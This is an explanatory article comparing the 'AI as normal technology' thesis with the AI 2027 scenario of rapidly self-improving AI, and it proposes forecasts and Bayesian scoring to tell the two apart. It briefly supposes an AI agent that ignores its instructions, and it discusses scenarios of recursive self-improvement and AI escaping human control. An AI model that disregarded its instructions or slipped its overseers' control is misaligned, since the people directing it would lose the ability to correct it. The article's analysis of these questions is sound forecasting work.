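# How to test whether AI is behaving like a normal technology or like a humanlike agent

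## What the two views claim, and where their predictions part

Since 2025, much of the public argument about where artificial intelligence (AI) is heading has centered on two views. On the normal-technology view, AI resembles electricity or the internet. It will change society a great deal, but over decades, because the barriers that slow it down are mostly outside the AI models. It will also remain a tool under human control. On the humanlike-agent view, AI is becoming an autonomous agent that will do nearly everything people do and then surpass them, and its effects will arrive fast and break with past trends. Proponents of this second view usually speak of "superintelligence" or "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

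The best-known statements of the two views happened to appear two weeks apart in April 2025. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published the essay "AI as Normal Technology". *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues (2025), presented the opposing view as a dated scenario that runs from mid-2025 to the arrival of superintelligence. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, heads the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario.

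The two groups have debated each other several times and have since written an essay together. They agree on most of what the next few years will look like, which makes it harder to test one view against the other.

### The normal-technology view: four stages from model to economy

Narayanan and Kapoor meant the statement "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and a prescription for how people should treat it. Data can help test the description and the prediction. The prescription makes the prediction a little harder to test, because if governments and firms follow it, AI may stay normal partly for that reason. They accept this. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they stressed that human choices could still produce radically different futures, including the one in AI 2027.

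The guide restates the core of the normal-technology thesis, which is that a long causal chain separates a gain in AI capability from its effect on society, and that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when researchers develop it. Calling AI "normal" in this sense does not mean that it is dull, or even predictable.

The chain has four stages. First, researchers improve methods, which makes models more capable. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, are the obvious example. Companies then turn those capabilities into products, which is difficult because buyers expect software to behave consistently and the behaviour of language models varies. During early adoption, individual users learn what a product is good for, where it fails and how to work around the failures. In the last and longest stage, adaptation, whole organisations and industries rearrange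 their work, and legislators may have to change the law.

In a conversation with the publisher Tim O'Reilly, Narayanan gave an example of adaptation. If a written request were enough to produce complex business software, it would no longer make sense to sell one program to thousands of clients and make each of them change how they work to suit it. Developers would instead work with each client to generate software for that team. Narayanan expects this change to take decades, and thinks how fast models improve will have little effect on that timeline.

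Each stage has its own measure and its own limits on how fast it can move. The table follows Narayanan's slides from a World Bank conference talk, in *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests of ability) | Researchers herding around the same ideas |
| Products | AI code editor | Uplift studies (trials of how much a tool helps its users) | The last mile of development; the gap between capability and reliability |
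| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation of software | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

The historical model for the normal-technology view is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove every machine through belts running at a single speed. Owners stacked the floors around that engine and put certain machines near it, whatever the order of the work. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but as History News Network recounts, the first factories to go electric just replaced the steam engine with a dynamo. The electricity worked from the start, but productivity barely improved until manufacturers rebuilt their factories, giving individual machines their own motors and laying out the floor to suit the product.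 Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates the shift to between 1880 and 1930, and judges the energy savings less important than the extra output that firms got from the same capital and labour. Narayanan and Kapoor put the delay between the first central power station and the productivity gains at about 40 years.

The two sides dispute how far the analogy applies to AI. A factory owner needed new machines and often a new building, whereas a lawyer or doctor can open a chatbot in a browser without asking anyone. AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, made this point in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its 2025 reply to the essay. It argued that AI is so general, and in some ways so like a person, that workers fit it into their jobs much as a lawyer consults a paralegal, often against company policy. It also accused Narayanan and Kapoor of looking at the most cautious adopters,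 such as hospitals and courts, when the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant deployment has removed one delay and has probably made diffusion (the process by which people come to use a technology and change their work around it) slightly faster, but they say the other delays remain.

The stages in the essay's model also feed back into each other, which matters for the comparison with AI 2027. Narayanan argues that models have already learned what they can from the internet and must now learn by doing, which requires them to be in use. In Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman reads the essay as holding that each advance in AI must wait for people to deploy the previous one widely. Self-driving cars are the favourite example. Better cars could drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data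 and, in turn, better cars, but safety limited how far developers could scale up each round, and the process took over two decades.

The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. How long learning takes depends on how much the learner gets from each hour of experience, and nobody has shown that machines must stay worse at this than people. This is a fair reply to the claim that learning is slow by nature. It is a weaker reply to the argument's other claim, that societies will not allow rapid experiments on patients, roads or economies, however capable the experimenter.

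### The humanlike-agent view: AI that speeds up AI research

AI 2027 avoids most of these barriers by starting with a different user. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, builds models that are especially good at AI research and uses them itself, so it doesn't need a buyer such as a hospital board to approve a purchase. In their reply to the essay, the authors name the three adopters who matter most to their story as the AI companies, the government and the military. Of these, the AI companies drive the events. They are skilled users, face little regulation, and already try their newest models on their own work.

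The scenario measures this with an "AI R&D progress multiplier." In early 2026, OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would have made in a week and a half without it, so the multiplier is 1.5. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress; the other half comes from more computing power. It includes the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to run, so it measures the speed of the whole research process. By January 2027, the company's newest model has tripled the pace of its algorithmic progress.

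In March 2027, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) retells the scenario, OpenBrain's AI becomes better than the best human coders at programming AI systems. On the Lawfare podcast, Lifland described the hypothesis that an AI that matches the best human coder, but works much faster and more cheaply, would significantly raise research productivity. Better research would produce better models, which would do still better research. In the scenario, this recursive self-improvement takes AI during 2027 from mostly being able to do a research engineer's job to beating all humans at all tasks. The scenario's writers thought this stretch could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster.

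Growth in the model is very steep but continuous, though critics often suppose that it jumps. It also eventually runs into limits. With a multiplier of 100, the cost of training a given model would halve every 3.65 days if it had previously halved every year. If human researchers would have run into diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten years, AI researchers would reach them after roughly 18 to 37 days. The forecast therefore depends on how much improvement is left to find as well as on how fast AI can find it.

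Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system, where an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. Their case does not depend on denying that AI could speed up AI research. A company that made ten years of algorithmic progress in one month would still need products, customers, and real-world data. In a footnote to the guide, they say that their thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens.

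### Pace, control and ceiling

Whether AI is "normal" involves three questions. The first, *pace*, is how soon AI will change the economy and daily life. The second, *control*, is whether AI will remain a tool that people direct or become an agent that acts on its own. The third, *ceiling*, is whether AI can far surpass people who have good tools, including AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI alone to far outperform trained people with tools in most fields. They think this is the fair comparison because people also get better as their tools do. In their view, machines far outperform people at chess because it rewards raw computation, of which people have little. Most tasks depend less on computation. Medical research is limited by missing knowledge, which someone has to collect, and writing is limited by the task itself. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence either incoherent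 or impossible, depending on the definition.

The AI Futures Project replies that we can say Mozart was cleverer than a tree shrew even if we can't say whether he was cleverer than Einstein. When the gap is wide enough, problems of definition don't matter. This seems right as a defence of the concept, but it leaves open whether AI could gain so large an advantage in a task like predicting an election, where some of the error may be impossible for any forecaster to remove.

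Evidence on one of these questions often doesn't help answer the others. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Derek Thompson (2026) accepted that the economy looked normal so far, with average growth and unemployment under 5% three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. But he still thought AI's dangers were abnormal enough to justify extraordinary action by governments. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026 that many readers hold this mixed view, and that the essay's two arguments are indeed different. The argument about jobs depends on slow diffusion, while the one about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability. An attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to reorganise itself, so even a decade of ordinary employment figures would provide little evidence about the risk of misuse.

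Whether people can control AI is also a separate question from how quickly it changes the economy. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critic who blogs as oliviahelens grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably nearer the truth about the labour market of 2035, but denies that this makes AI just another tool. The critic objects that they wrongly infer "this is continuous with past technologies" from "impacts arrive gradually", and then infer "normal" from that. An AI agent that ignored its instructions would be a problem for the tool view even in an economy growing at 2% a year. Conversely, obedient software could spread through offices in three years and put millions out of work while a person remained in charge of it.

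The guide makes much the same point about its own arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument is that better capabilities will not overcome the barriers to diffusion. Their safety argument is that people can control AI without first solving alignment, the problem of training AI systems to share human values. Because these arguments "don't overlap much", a reader can coherently accept one and doubt the other. But Narayanan and Kapoor say this holds only once the reader has accepted a few basic premises, above all the one about superintelligence. The claim about the ceiling is therefore somewhat more basic than the other two, since a low ceiling helps both arguments and strong evidence for a high one would weaken both.

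That may explain why, in the same guide, they call a middle position surprisingly hard to construct and expect that if they are wrong, they will be wrong "wholesale". It also fits the findings of the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which identified two clusters among AI experts, one seeing AI as a "controllable tool" and the other as an "uncontrollable agent". Membership correlated strongly with when the experts wanted AGI to be developed and how controllable they believed AI systems to be. This correlation describes which opinions people tend to hold together, and it doesn't justify counting one piece of evidence three times.

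### Where the forecasts agree and when they diverge

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, hosted a two-day workshop on the dispute. Kapoor, Larsen from the AI 2027 team and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended. They looked for near-term questions on which the two sides strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint essay, and both groups revised it until it stated their views. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

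The agreement depends on how the joint essay defines strong AGI. The term means AI systems that can learn, adapt, generalise to new situations, work on their own and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans. Such systems could do virtually everything people do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. The essay's shorthand for them is "humans in the cloud".

Both sides say that AI before strong AGI is a normal technology. When it takes over a task, the people who did it will probably be able to move to another. When it automates part of AI research, some other part becomes the bottleneck, so research accelerates but not dramatically. Industries hand over work slowly, as they come to trust the systems and build procedures around them. Both sides expected AI to match experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. Neither would be much surprised if AI still could not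 reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029.

Both sides also agree that things will not be normal if developers build and deploy strong AGI within the decade. People have kept their place through earlier waves of automation by moving to work that machines could not do, but strong AGI would by definition be better than people at taking up new work. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in such a world their framework would have failed or stopped being useful. They do not expect this, because they think strong AGI cannot be built in a laboratory and would have to develop through use in the world, at the pace that such use allows. If it came by that slower route, their framework might remain useful for much of its development.

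According to a footnote giving the *AI 2027* view, AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before the first strong AGI, particularly if years pass between AI matching top humans at many jobs and matching them at nearly all.

The remaining disagreement is about dates. The title of AI 2027 has misled people about its forecast. When it was published, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for strong AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving, were later.

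| Forecaster | Median for strong AGI, April 2025 | Median in the joint essay, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
| Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |
| Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |

In 2026 their forecasts moved back towards the present. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The Automated Coder milestone is reached when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is much narrower than strong AGI, so these dates do not belong in the table above.

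Later in the year, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the forecasts slightly again. A new co-forecaster, working with Kokotajlo and Lifland, gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The group also clarified that its dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a missed date would not count against the forecasters if a government had slowed the companies down.

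Until those dates, the two views predict much the same world. A tester who waits for the difference to show up in national statistics may get an answer only once strong AGI has arrived. If it doesn't arrive, the wait could be even longer, because an uneventful 2030 would fit both Narayanan and Kapoor's expectations and Lifland's median of 2035. Most tests therefore have to look for early signs, which are changes that would have to happen first if the events in AI 2027 were under way. The joint essay ends by calling for measurements of this kind.

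Many candidate tests do not separate the two views. The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario and finds that progress has been roughly 70 to 90% as fast as predicted; at 75%, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. That is an impressive record for a forecast written in early 2025, but it is weaker evidence against the normal-technology view than it appears, because Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". They had noticed that a 2021 forecast by Kokotajlo was remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects. The AI Futures Project's grading shows some of the same pattern. The scenario's largest error was about how prominent AI would be in the public mind. As far as the forecasters could tell, the Chinese government had also not merged the country's AI projects, which the scenario predicted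 would happen by mid-2026.

The speed-up of research inside AI companies is more informative, because AI 2027's whole causal model depends on it. Actual progress on this measure was well behind the scenario's overall pace, partly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers when the scenario began.

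## How to write a prediction that can tell the views apart

A forecast helps decide between the two views only if its outcome is more likely under one than under the other. To write such a forecast, the forecaster chooses a claim on which the views differ, picks a quantity to represent it, writes the rule for deciding whether the forecast came true, and records how likely the outcome is under each view. The forecaster has to record these probabilities before the result is known, because afterwards it is easy to believe that one's own side expected it.

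### From a claim to a question

Only part of the dispute is about what will happen. In its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project lists six of their theses that it rejects. Three can become forecasts: that advanced AI will be slow to spread, that AI progress has strict "speed limits", and that people can keep AI safe by controlling it without first aligning it. The thesis that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible" is partly a matter of definition. The other two are advice about which risks deserve attention, which measurements alone can't settle.

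Loose wording can also make a prediction untestable. In their joint essay for Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, both groups say that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet, but acknowledge that this is hard to make precise. Nobody could show them to be wrong without some measure of how big a deal the internet was.

Claims about mechanisms are often easier to test than claims about long-run outcomes, because the evidence can come sooner. Cotra and Narayanan discussed one such mechanism in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* An AI agent that books travel has to learn from its failures in real conditions. Its developers must wait for that data, and customers may not want to be test subjects. A reader commenting on the joint essay suggested numbers for this, asking whether Narayanan and Kapoor thought it extremely unlikely that an AI system could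 handle complex bookings after seeing 10 examples instead of 10,000. A developer could test whether a system can do this without waiting for national statistics.

Choosing a quantity to predict involves a trade-off between how easily the prediction can be settled and how closely it matches the claim. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has a question on whether "human-machine intelligence parity" will arrive before 2040. So that it can be settled, the question defines parity by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave it a 95% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor were not surprised, because meeting such a watered-down definition means little for how AI will affect the world. They call this a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

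Their complaint is fair, but forecasters should respond by choosing better quantities to ask about rather than by giving up. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study by Bick, Blandin and Deming which found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most of them used it rarely, so this came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Both figures come from the same survey, but the share of hours is the better one to predict for a forecaster who wants to know whether AI is changing work.

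The threshold and date determine how hard the question is. *Long range subjective probability* (2016), which discusses forecasts of up to 100 years, places fair long-range questions in a "Goldilocks zone" of difficulty. Nobody can name the US president 25 years ahead, so asking for one favors people who think all such forecasting is hopeless. Some other outcomes are so obvious that predicting them shows no skill. Slow-moving quantities, such as national borders or countries' GDP rankings, suit long forecasts better. Similarly, a prediction will rarely tell two views apart if both sides consider the outcome nearly certain or nearly impossible.

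A prediction also needs a source that can settle it and a rule for unclear cases. A comment under the post *What indicators should we watch to disambiguate AGI* gives an unusually detailed forecast. The commenter imagined AI that made the researchers at an AI company as productive as if they worked ten times faster without advanced AI. The commenter gave this a probability of about 20% for January 2027, or 25% with some extra time for staff to adopt the tools, then asked whether it would change the post author's mind about AGI by 2030, and guessed that it would not do so substantially. But the forecast has no public source. Only the company could measure the speed-up, and even the company would have to estimate how fast its staff would have worked without AI.

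### How much a result should move a judgement

Once the forecaster has written down a probability for each view, a standard formula gives the effect of the result:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are the odds on the normal-technology view before the result, so a reader who thinks the two views equally likely starts with odds of 1. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the outcome if the normal-technology view is true, divided by its probability if the humanlike-agent view is true. The probability of a view is the odds on it divided by one plus those odds.

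Two made-up cases show how the choice of question affects how much a result should change a reader's mind. Suppose a forecaster asks whether AI will beat human experts on a well-known benchmark by some date, and gives this a probability of 0.90 under the normal-technology view and 0.95 under the humanlike-agent view. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.95, and an undecided reader's confidence in the normal-technology view falls from 50% to about 49%. Now suppose the forecaster instead asks whether AI will make research at a leading company ten times faster, and gives this probabilities of 0.05 and 0.40. If that happens, the likelihood ratio is 0.125, and the reader's confidence falls from 50% to about 11%.

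| Illustrative question | Answer | Probability, normal-technology view | Probability, humanlike-agent view | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in normal-technology view, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI beats experts on a benchmark | Yes | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 49% |
| AI beats experts on a benchmark | No | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.00 | 67% |
| AI makes research ten times faster | Yes | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.125 | 11% |
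| AI makes research ten times faster | No | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.58 | 61% |

The "no" answers are easy to forget. The undecided reader should expect a "no" on the research question 77.5% of the time, and each one is modest evidence for the normal-technology view. Someone who asks only about dramatic events and keeps score only when they happen will end up with a biased record. (Adding up several answers needs some care, because the questions often overlap.)

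The reader's starting point also matters. A reader who began 80% confident in the normal-technology view would still be 33% confident after a "yes" on the research question. Small differences between small probabilities matter too. If the forecaster had written 0.01 instead of 0.05, the undecided reader would have ended at 2%, not 11%. That change shifts the odds by a factor of five, though people tend to treat both 1% and 5% as "unlikely". It is therefore best for each side to supply its own numbers.

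### Benchmark saturation: a result both sides expected

A real example of the benchmark case appears in Asterisk, where both groups thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would "saturate" every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 or Gemini 2.5, which were then leading models. They meant that AI would outscore the best human experts on any question in those tests. The tests included Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions; SWE-Bench, which tests fixing real software; and RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering. The groups added that AI might saturate even the third version of ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles, and that a single system might do all this without special tuning for each test.

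A forecast needs a rule for unclear cases. Suppose the question is whether AI will saturate ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2028, and a model beats the best people with a test setup adapted to it but falls short on the standard one. The two scores would support different answers. Settling this case would matter little, though, because both sides thought saturation could come that soon, so either answer would not do much to help an undecided reader choose between their views.

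The two groups disagree about what saturation means. Narayanan and Kapoor think these benchmarks have poor construct validity. A system could resolve SWE-Bench problems better than any person and still be unable to start replacing software engineers. They expect that for at least the next 50 years there will be many jobs in which people outperform the best AI. AI 2027 agrees that there is an important gap between scores and usefulness, but describes it as smaller. It treats RE-Bench and HCAST, a collection of software tasks, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

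A better question would therefore be how many years pass between AI matching experts on tests of a job's main tasks and employers needing far fewer people to do that job. The two groups should give quite different answers, and counting can start in each occupation as soon as AI reaches that level on its tests.

### Rewriting "impacts will be slow"

In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative economic and social impacts to be slow, "on the timescale of decades". Nobody can settle that claim as it stands, because it fixes neither the impacts nor the date at which someone should check. Here is one version that somebody could settle:

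*Will output per hour in US nonfarm businesses be at least 25% higher in 2032 than in 2027, on the annual figures that the Bureau of Labor Statistics has published by 30 September 2033?*

Each part of the question gives something up.

| Part | Choice | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | Economic | Effects on politics, schooling and private life |
| Quantity | Output per hour | Benefits that official output figures miss |
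| Place | United States | Countries that adopt AI faster or more slowly |
| Threshold | 25% in five years | A large acceleration that falls short of the line |
| Date | 2032 | Anything that happens later |
| Source | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Later revisions to the figures |
| Unclear cases | The figure counts whatever caused it; if the Bureau replaces the series, use the nearest successor | Proof that AI was responsible |

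The share of working hours in which people use AI would give a result sooner than output per hour. But it measures adoption rather than impact, and it would not rise if an AI agent did a whole job overnight. That would be a serious defect in a test of whether AI is becoming an autonomous agent.

Reaching the threshold of 25% growth over five years takes about 4.6% a year. Growth of 2% a year, which is fairly ordinary for the United States, adds about 10% over that period. Growth of 3.5% a year would be a remarkable boom, but it would add only 19%, so the answer would be "no". A lower threshold would count such a boom as a "yes", but Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably say that they expect a good run of growth from a general-purpose technology.

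The date is the hardest choice. Of the three AI 2027 authors who took part in the joint essay, two gave median dates for strong AGI that fall after the question closes. In AI 2027, AI companies also use the best systems on their own research first, so strong AGI could exist in 2032 with little effect on national figures. Moving the date to 2040 would make the question much more decisive, but the answer would come far too late for most people who want it.

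Suppose, again for illustration, that the probability of a "yes" is 0.02 under the normal-technology view and 0.25 under the humanlike-agent view. A reader who starts at 50% on the normal-technology view would drop to about 7% after a "yes" but rise to only about 57% after a "no". The question could therefore give strong evidence against the normal-technology view but only weak evidence for it. Questions about the early steps in the AI 2027 story, such as the automation of AI research, should give more information in the meantime.

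### Could anything refute the normal-technology view?

Narayanan and Kapoor have said several things that make their view look hard to refute. They wrote in the original essay that differences in worldview between the two camps are "unlikely to be empirically resolved". This may be true of the camps, since people with a lot invested in a view can reinterpret almost anything, but evidence could still change other people's minds. Most of the difficulties below only make the view slower or more awkward to test, but one of them, an exemption for "discontinuities", would make it untestable if the view's defenders used the exemption freely.

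Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they take to be the median outcome. They also make predictions meant to show whether AI is behaving like normal technology, but attach no probabilities to them. Elsewhere in the essay, they explain why they distrust probabilities of AI catastrophe. A sound estimate needs either a class of similar past events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker. AI risk has neither, so estimates depend on personal judgement and often differ by orders of magnitude.

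This is a good argument about catastrophe, but it is much weaker when applied to the speed of adoption, where the normal-technology view depends on comparisons with the past adoption of electricity, computers and the internet. If these cases are similar enough to support a forecast of decades, they are similar enough to support a rough probability that adoption will cross a given threshold by 2032. A reader who fills in the missing numbers should try a range of them and check whether the conclusion changes.

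When the AI 2027 authors ask what the world will look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that it will look much like 2025. When pressed about 2035 or 2045, they decline to give a scenario. They explain in *AI as Normal Technology* that this kind of forecasting is meaningful only within the other worldview.

A test needs only a yes-or-no prediction about a quantity. People who expect gradual change can make one as well as anyone, even though, as Narayanan and Kapoor rightly say, they have no year of transformation to offer. Narayanan and Kapoor have themselves made dated claims, including the one about jobs over the next 50 years. That claim will take decades to confirm but could be proved wrong much sooner.

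In the same guide, they call the thesis "almost tautological". They reduce it to its causal framework, the long chain of causes between AI capabilities and their effects on society, and say that anyone who shares this understanding already subscribes to the thesis, which they describe as "a very weak claim". If the thesis were only this, no measurement could count against it, because even the events in AI 2027 pass through a chain of causes.

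A related worry is that the word "normal" may cover too much. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains about an interview in which Narayanan seemed to describe AI systems to which chief executives could hand most or all of their big decisions. The author wonders what wouldn't count as normal if such systems do.

But the guide also explains that two contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them, whereas a real tautology has no coherent rival. The disputed claims are the ones Narayanan and Kapoor add to the framework: that the chain takes decades to work through, and that better AI cannot shorten it much because the main barriers lie outside the system. Those claims could be false, so a test should target them rather than the framework.

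**Narayanan and Kapoor say that new models should not change anyone's mind about their view.** Interest in the essay rose after OpenAI's August 2025 release of GPT-5 disappointed many people. They found this strange. They had predicted slow effects even if capabilities kept improving fast, so a weak model did not support their view, and a breakthrough the next day should not make anyone more sceptical of it.

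In terms of the formula, they were saying that news about capabilities has a likelihood ratio close to 1. For most model releases that seems right. It can't be right for every breakthrough, because they accept that recursive self-improvement would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. Suppose the chance that they are wrong is 50% with recursive self-improvement and 10% without it. These numbers are only an illustration. If a breakthrough raises the probability of recursive self-improvement from 10% to 30%, the overall chance that they are wrong rises from 14% to 22%:

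- before: 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.14
- after: 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.22

So some breakthroughs should change a reader's view, though perhaps only a little. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a harder test. They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which evaluates AI agents, into an early warning system that detects when agents cross the capability thresholds needed for large effects in a given field. Crossing a threshold would not guarantee those effects, but they expect it to test their claims about other barriers much more severely. If agents crossed the threshold in a field and the field changed completely within two years, those other barriers would not have been holding it back.

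**They make an exception for discontinuities.** In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that the framework is correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example through recursive self-improvement. This is the most serious difficulty. If AI transformed the economy in three years, a defender could call that the discontinuity and say that the framework had been correct until then, so even that outcome would not refute it.

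Narayanan and Kapoor have mostly ruled out this defense themselves. In the joint essay in Asterisk, they accept that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the normal-technology view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". A discontinuity of that kind before about the end of 2035 would therefore count against them. The "and/or" leaves a little room to say that the view was no longer useful rather than wrong, but a forecaster can avoid this ambiguity by asking whether companies will develop and deploy strong AGI by a stated date.

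In the keynote, Narayanan also predicts that no milestone a company reaches in its laboratory, including recursive self-improvement, will suddenly put everyone out of work. Testing this requires first deciding what counts as recursive self-improvement. Narayanan points out that the term could cover an AI system that tries thousands of small changes to its design and keeps the ones that work, which he regards as a glorified version of something researchers have done for years. It could also mean replacing the creativity of the worldwide community of AI researchers. A company's announcement of the first kind would prove very little, but mass unemployment soon after the second would clearly contradict his view.

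In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people may not know whether developers have built AGI, even after it happens. By July 2026, Narayanan was willing to say that AGI was in one sense already here, since existing models could transform the economy over a couple of decades even if they never improved. Other people mean something very different by the term. This is also a problem for the joint essay's concession, because if a view fails when strong AGI arrives, its supporters can keep defending it for as long as people can dispute whether strong AGI has arrived.

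The remedy is to ask about something AGI would cause rather than about AGI itself. The AI Futures Project's Automated Coder milestone is a step in this direction, but it still depends on a hypothetical choice about what a company would rather give up. An outsider could more easily check whether a leading AI company had cut its human engineering staff by 90% while continuing to release better models. This test is crude and would miss a company that kept its engineers for other reasons, but people could agree on the answer.

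**A forecast can come true because people followed the forecasters' advice.** Steve Newman of Second Thoughts pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow change over decades depends partly on choices they recommend, whereas AI 2027 only makes predictions. Suppose that in 2032 hospitals are still slow to use AI for diagnosis because regulators require long trials. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted slow adoption in high-consequence tasks, partly because of regulation, and urged governments to regulate new uses of this kind as they arise. Their forecast would be correct and they would deserve credit for it, but it would reveal little about whether hospitals would have moved slowly without the regulation.

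One way around this is to look where the rules are weak. In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say they have not seen rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks "even in the absence of regulation". This claim is much easier to disprove than the one about hospitals, and a forecaster could test it by comparing two countries with different rules, or by following a risky task that no regulator covers. Another option is a conditional forecast, which counts only if legislators pass no major restrictions before the closing date. If they do, the forecast is void and provides no evidence for either view.

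The AI Futures Project's predictions have a similar problem, since a government that slowed AI companies down would also give the project an excuse for a missed date. It is only fair to apply the same condition to both views.

Successful regulation is some evidence for the normal-technology view's claim that people will remain in control of AI, because a society that decides to slow a technology down and manages to do so has shown some control over it. Narayanan said in his keynote that this future is "not guaranteed" and that he wants to work towards it. A tester should record why adoption was slow as well as how slow it was, because the reason is evidence about control.

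### When neither view is right

The calculations so far assume that one of the two views is true, but there are other possibilities. Derek Thompson's view combines an ordinary economy with abnormal dangers. Farrell and Shalizi (2026) offer a more radical alternative in *AI as Social Technology*. Farrell's *Understanding AI as a social technology* compares that alternative with the two better-known papers.

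Farrell and Shalizi compare large AI models to markets and bureaucracies, and think it is a mistake to see the models as agents in the making. Markets and bureaucracies help people manage a complex world by simplifying it. A price reduces everything that goes into producing a good to one number, and a census reduces a population to a few categories. A language model does something similar to an enormous body of text. Every simplification leaves something out, and usually helps some people at the expense of others. Farrell and Shalizi are interested in what AI leaves out, who gains from that, and how AI interacts with the simplifications that institutions already use.

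They decline to test this view against accounts of AGI because they think a complex description is more likely to be accurate than a stylised argument, so the comparison would "load the dice heavily in our favor". They also say that they are not trying to predict the future, and they consider the fights over timelines "irresolvable". But they do predict that neither today's leading models nor their near-future descendants will be systematically better than collective human processes at reliably making bureaucratic trade-offs. This prediction is hard to score because they also argue that nobody has an objective way to weigh such trade-offs.

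Another of Farrell and Shalizi's claims would be easier to test. Drawing on the political scientist Daniel Berliner, they argue that AI is good at finding broad patterns in public comments on a policy but poor at noticing the rare comment that contains something new. An agency could add 20 original suggestions to 10,000 routine comments and compare how many its staff and an AI system find. If AI still missed them in 2030 while identifying the broad patterns well, their view would gain some support.

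A third view also changes how to report a result. Suppose a reader gives 40% to the normal-technology view, 40% to the humanlike-agent view and 20% to some third view. Then something happens that had a probability of 0.05 on the normal-technology view, 0.10 on the humanlike-agent view and 0.60 on the third. Multiplying each starting figure by the matching probability and rescaling the results to total 100% gives about 11%, 22% and 67%. The odds between the two main views started even and are now two to one in favour of the humanlike-agent view, just as they would be without the third. But a reader who had left out the third view, and so started at 50% for each of the other two, would now be 67% confident in the humanlike-agent view, even though its own supporters had thought the result unlikely.

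## How to measure the speed at which AI is taken up

Adoption statistics can help test Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI will spread slowly, but they are easy to misread. In the second half of 2026, about 75% of American adults had used generative AI at some time. About 40% of workers used it in their jobs, and it helped with about 5% of all working hours. Whether AI seems to have spread widely or hardly at all therefore depends on which figure is quoted.

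### From access to reorganised work

The loosest measure of adoption is access. A company can give a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight by updating a chatbot, so access can rise without anyone changing what they do.

A slightly stricter measure is whether someone has ever used AI. The 75% figure comes from Wham (2026), *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI*, an announcement by a technology trade association. It was up from 45% two years earlier, but only 30% of adults used AI every day. This measure counts a person who once asked a chatbot for a recipe the same as a programmer who uses one all day.

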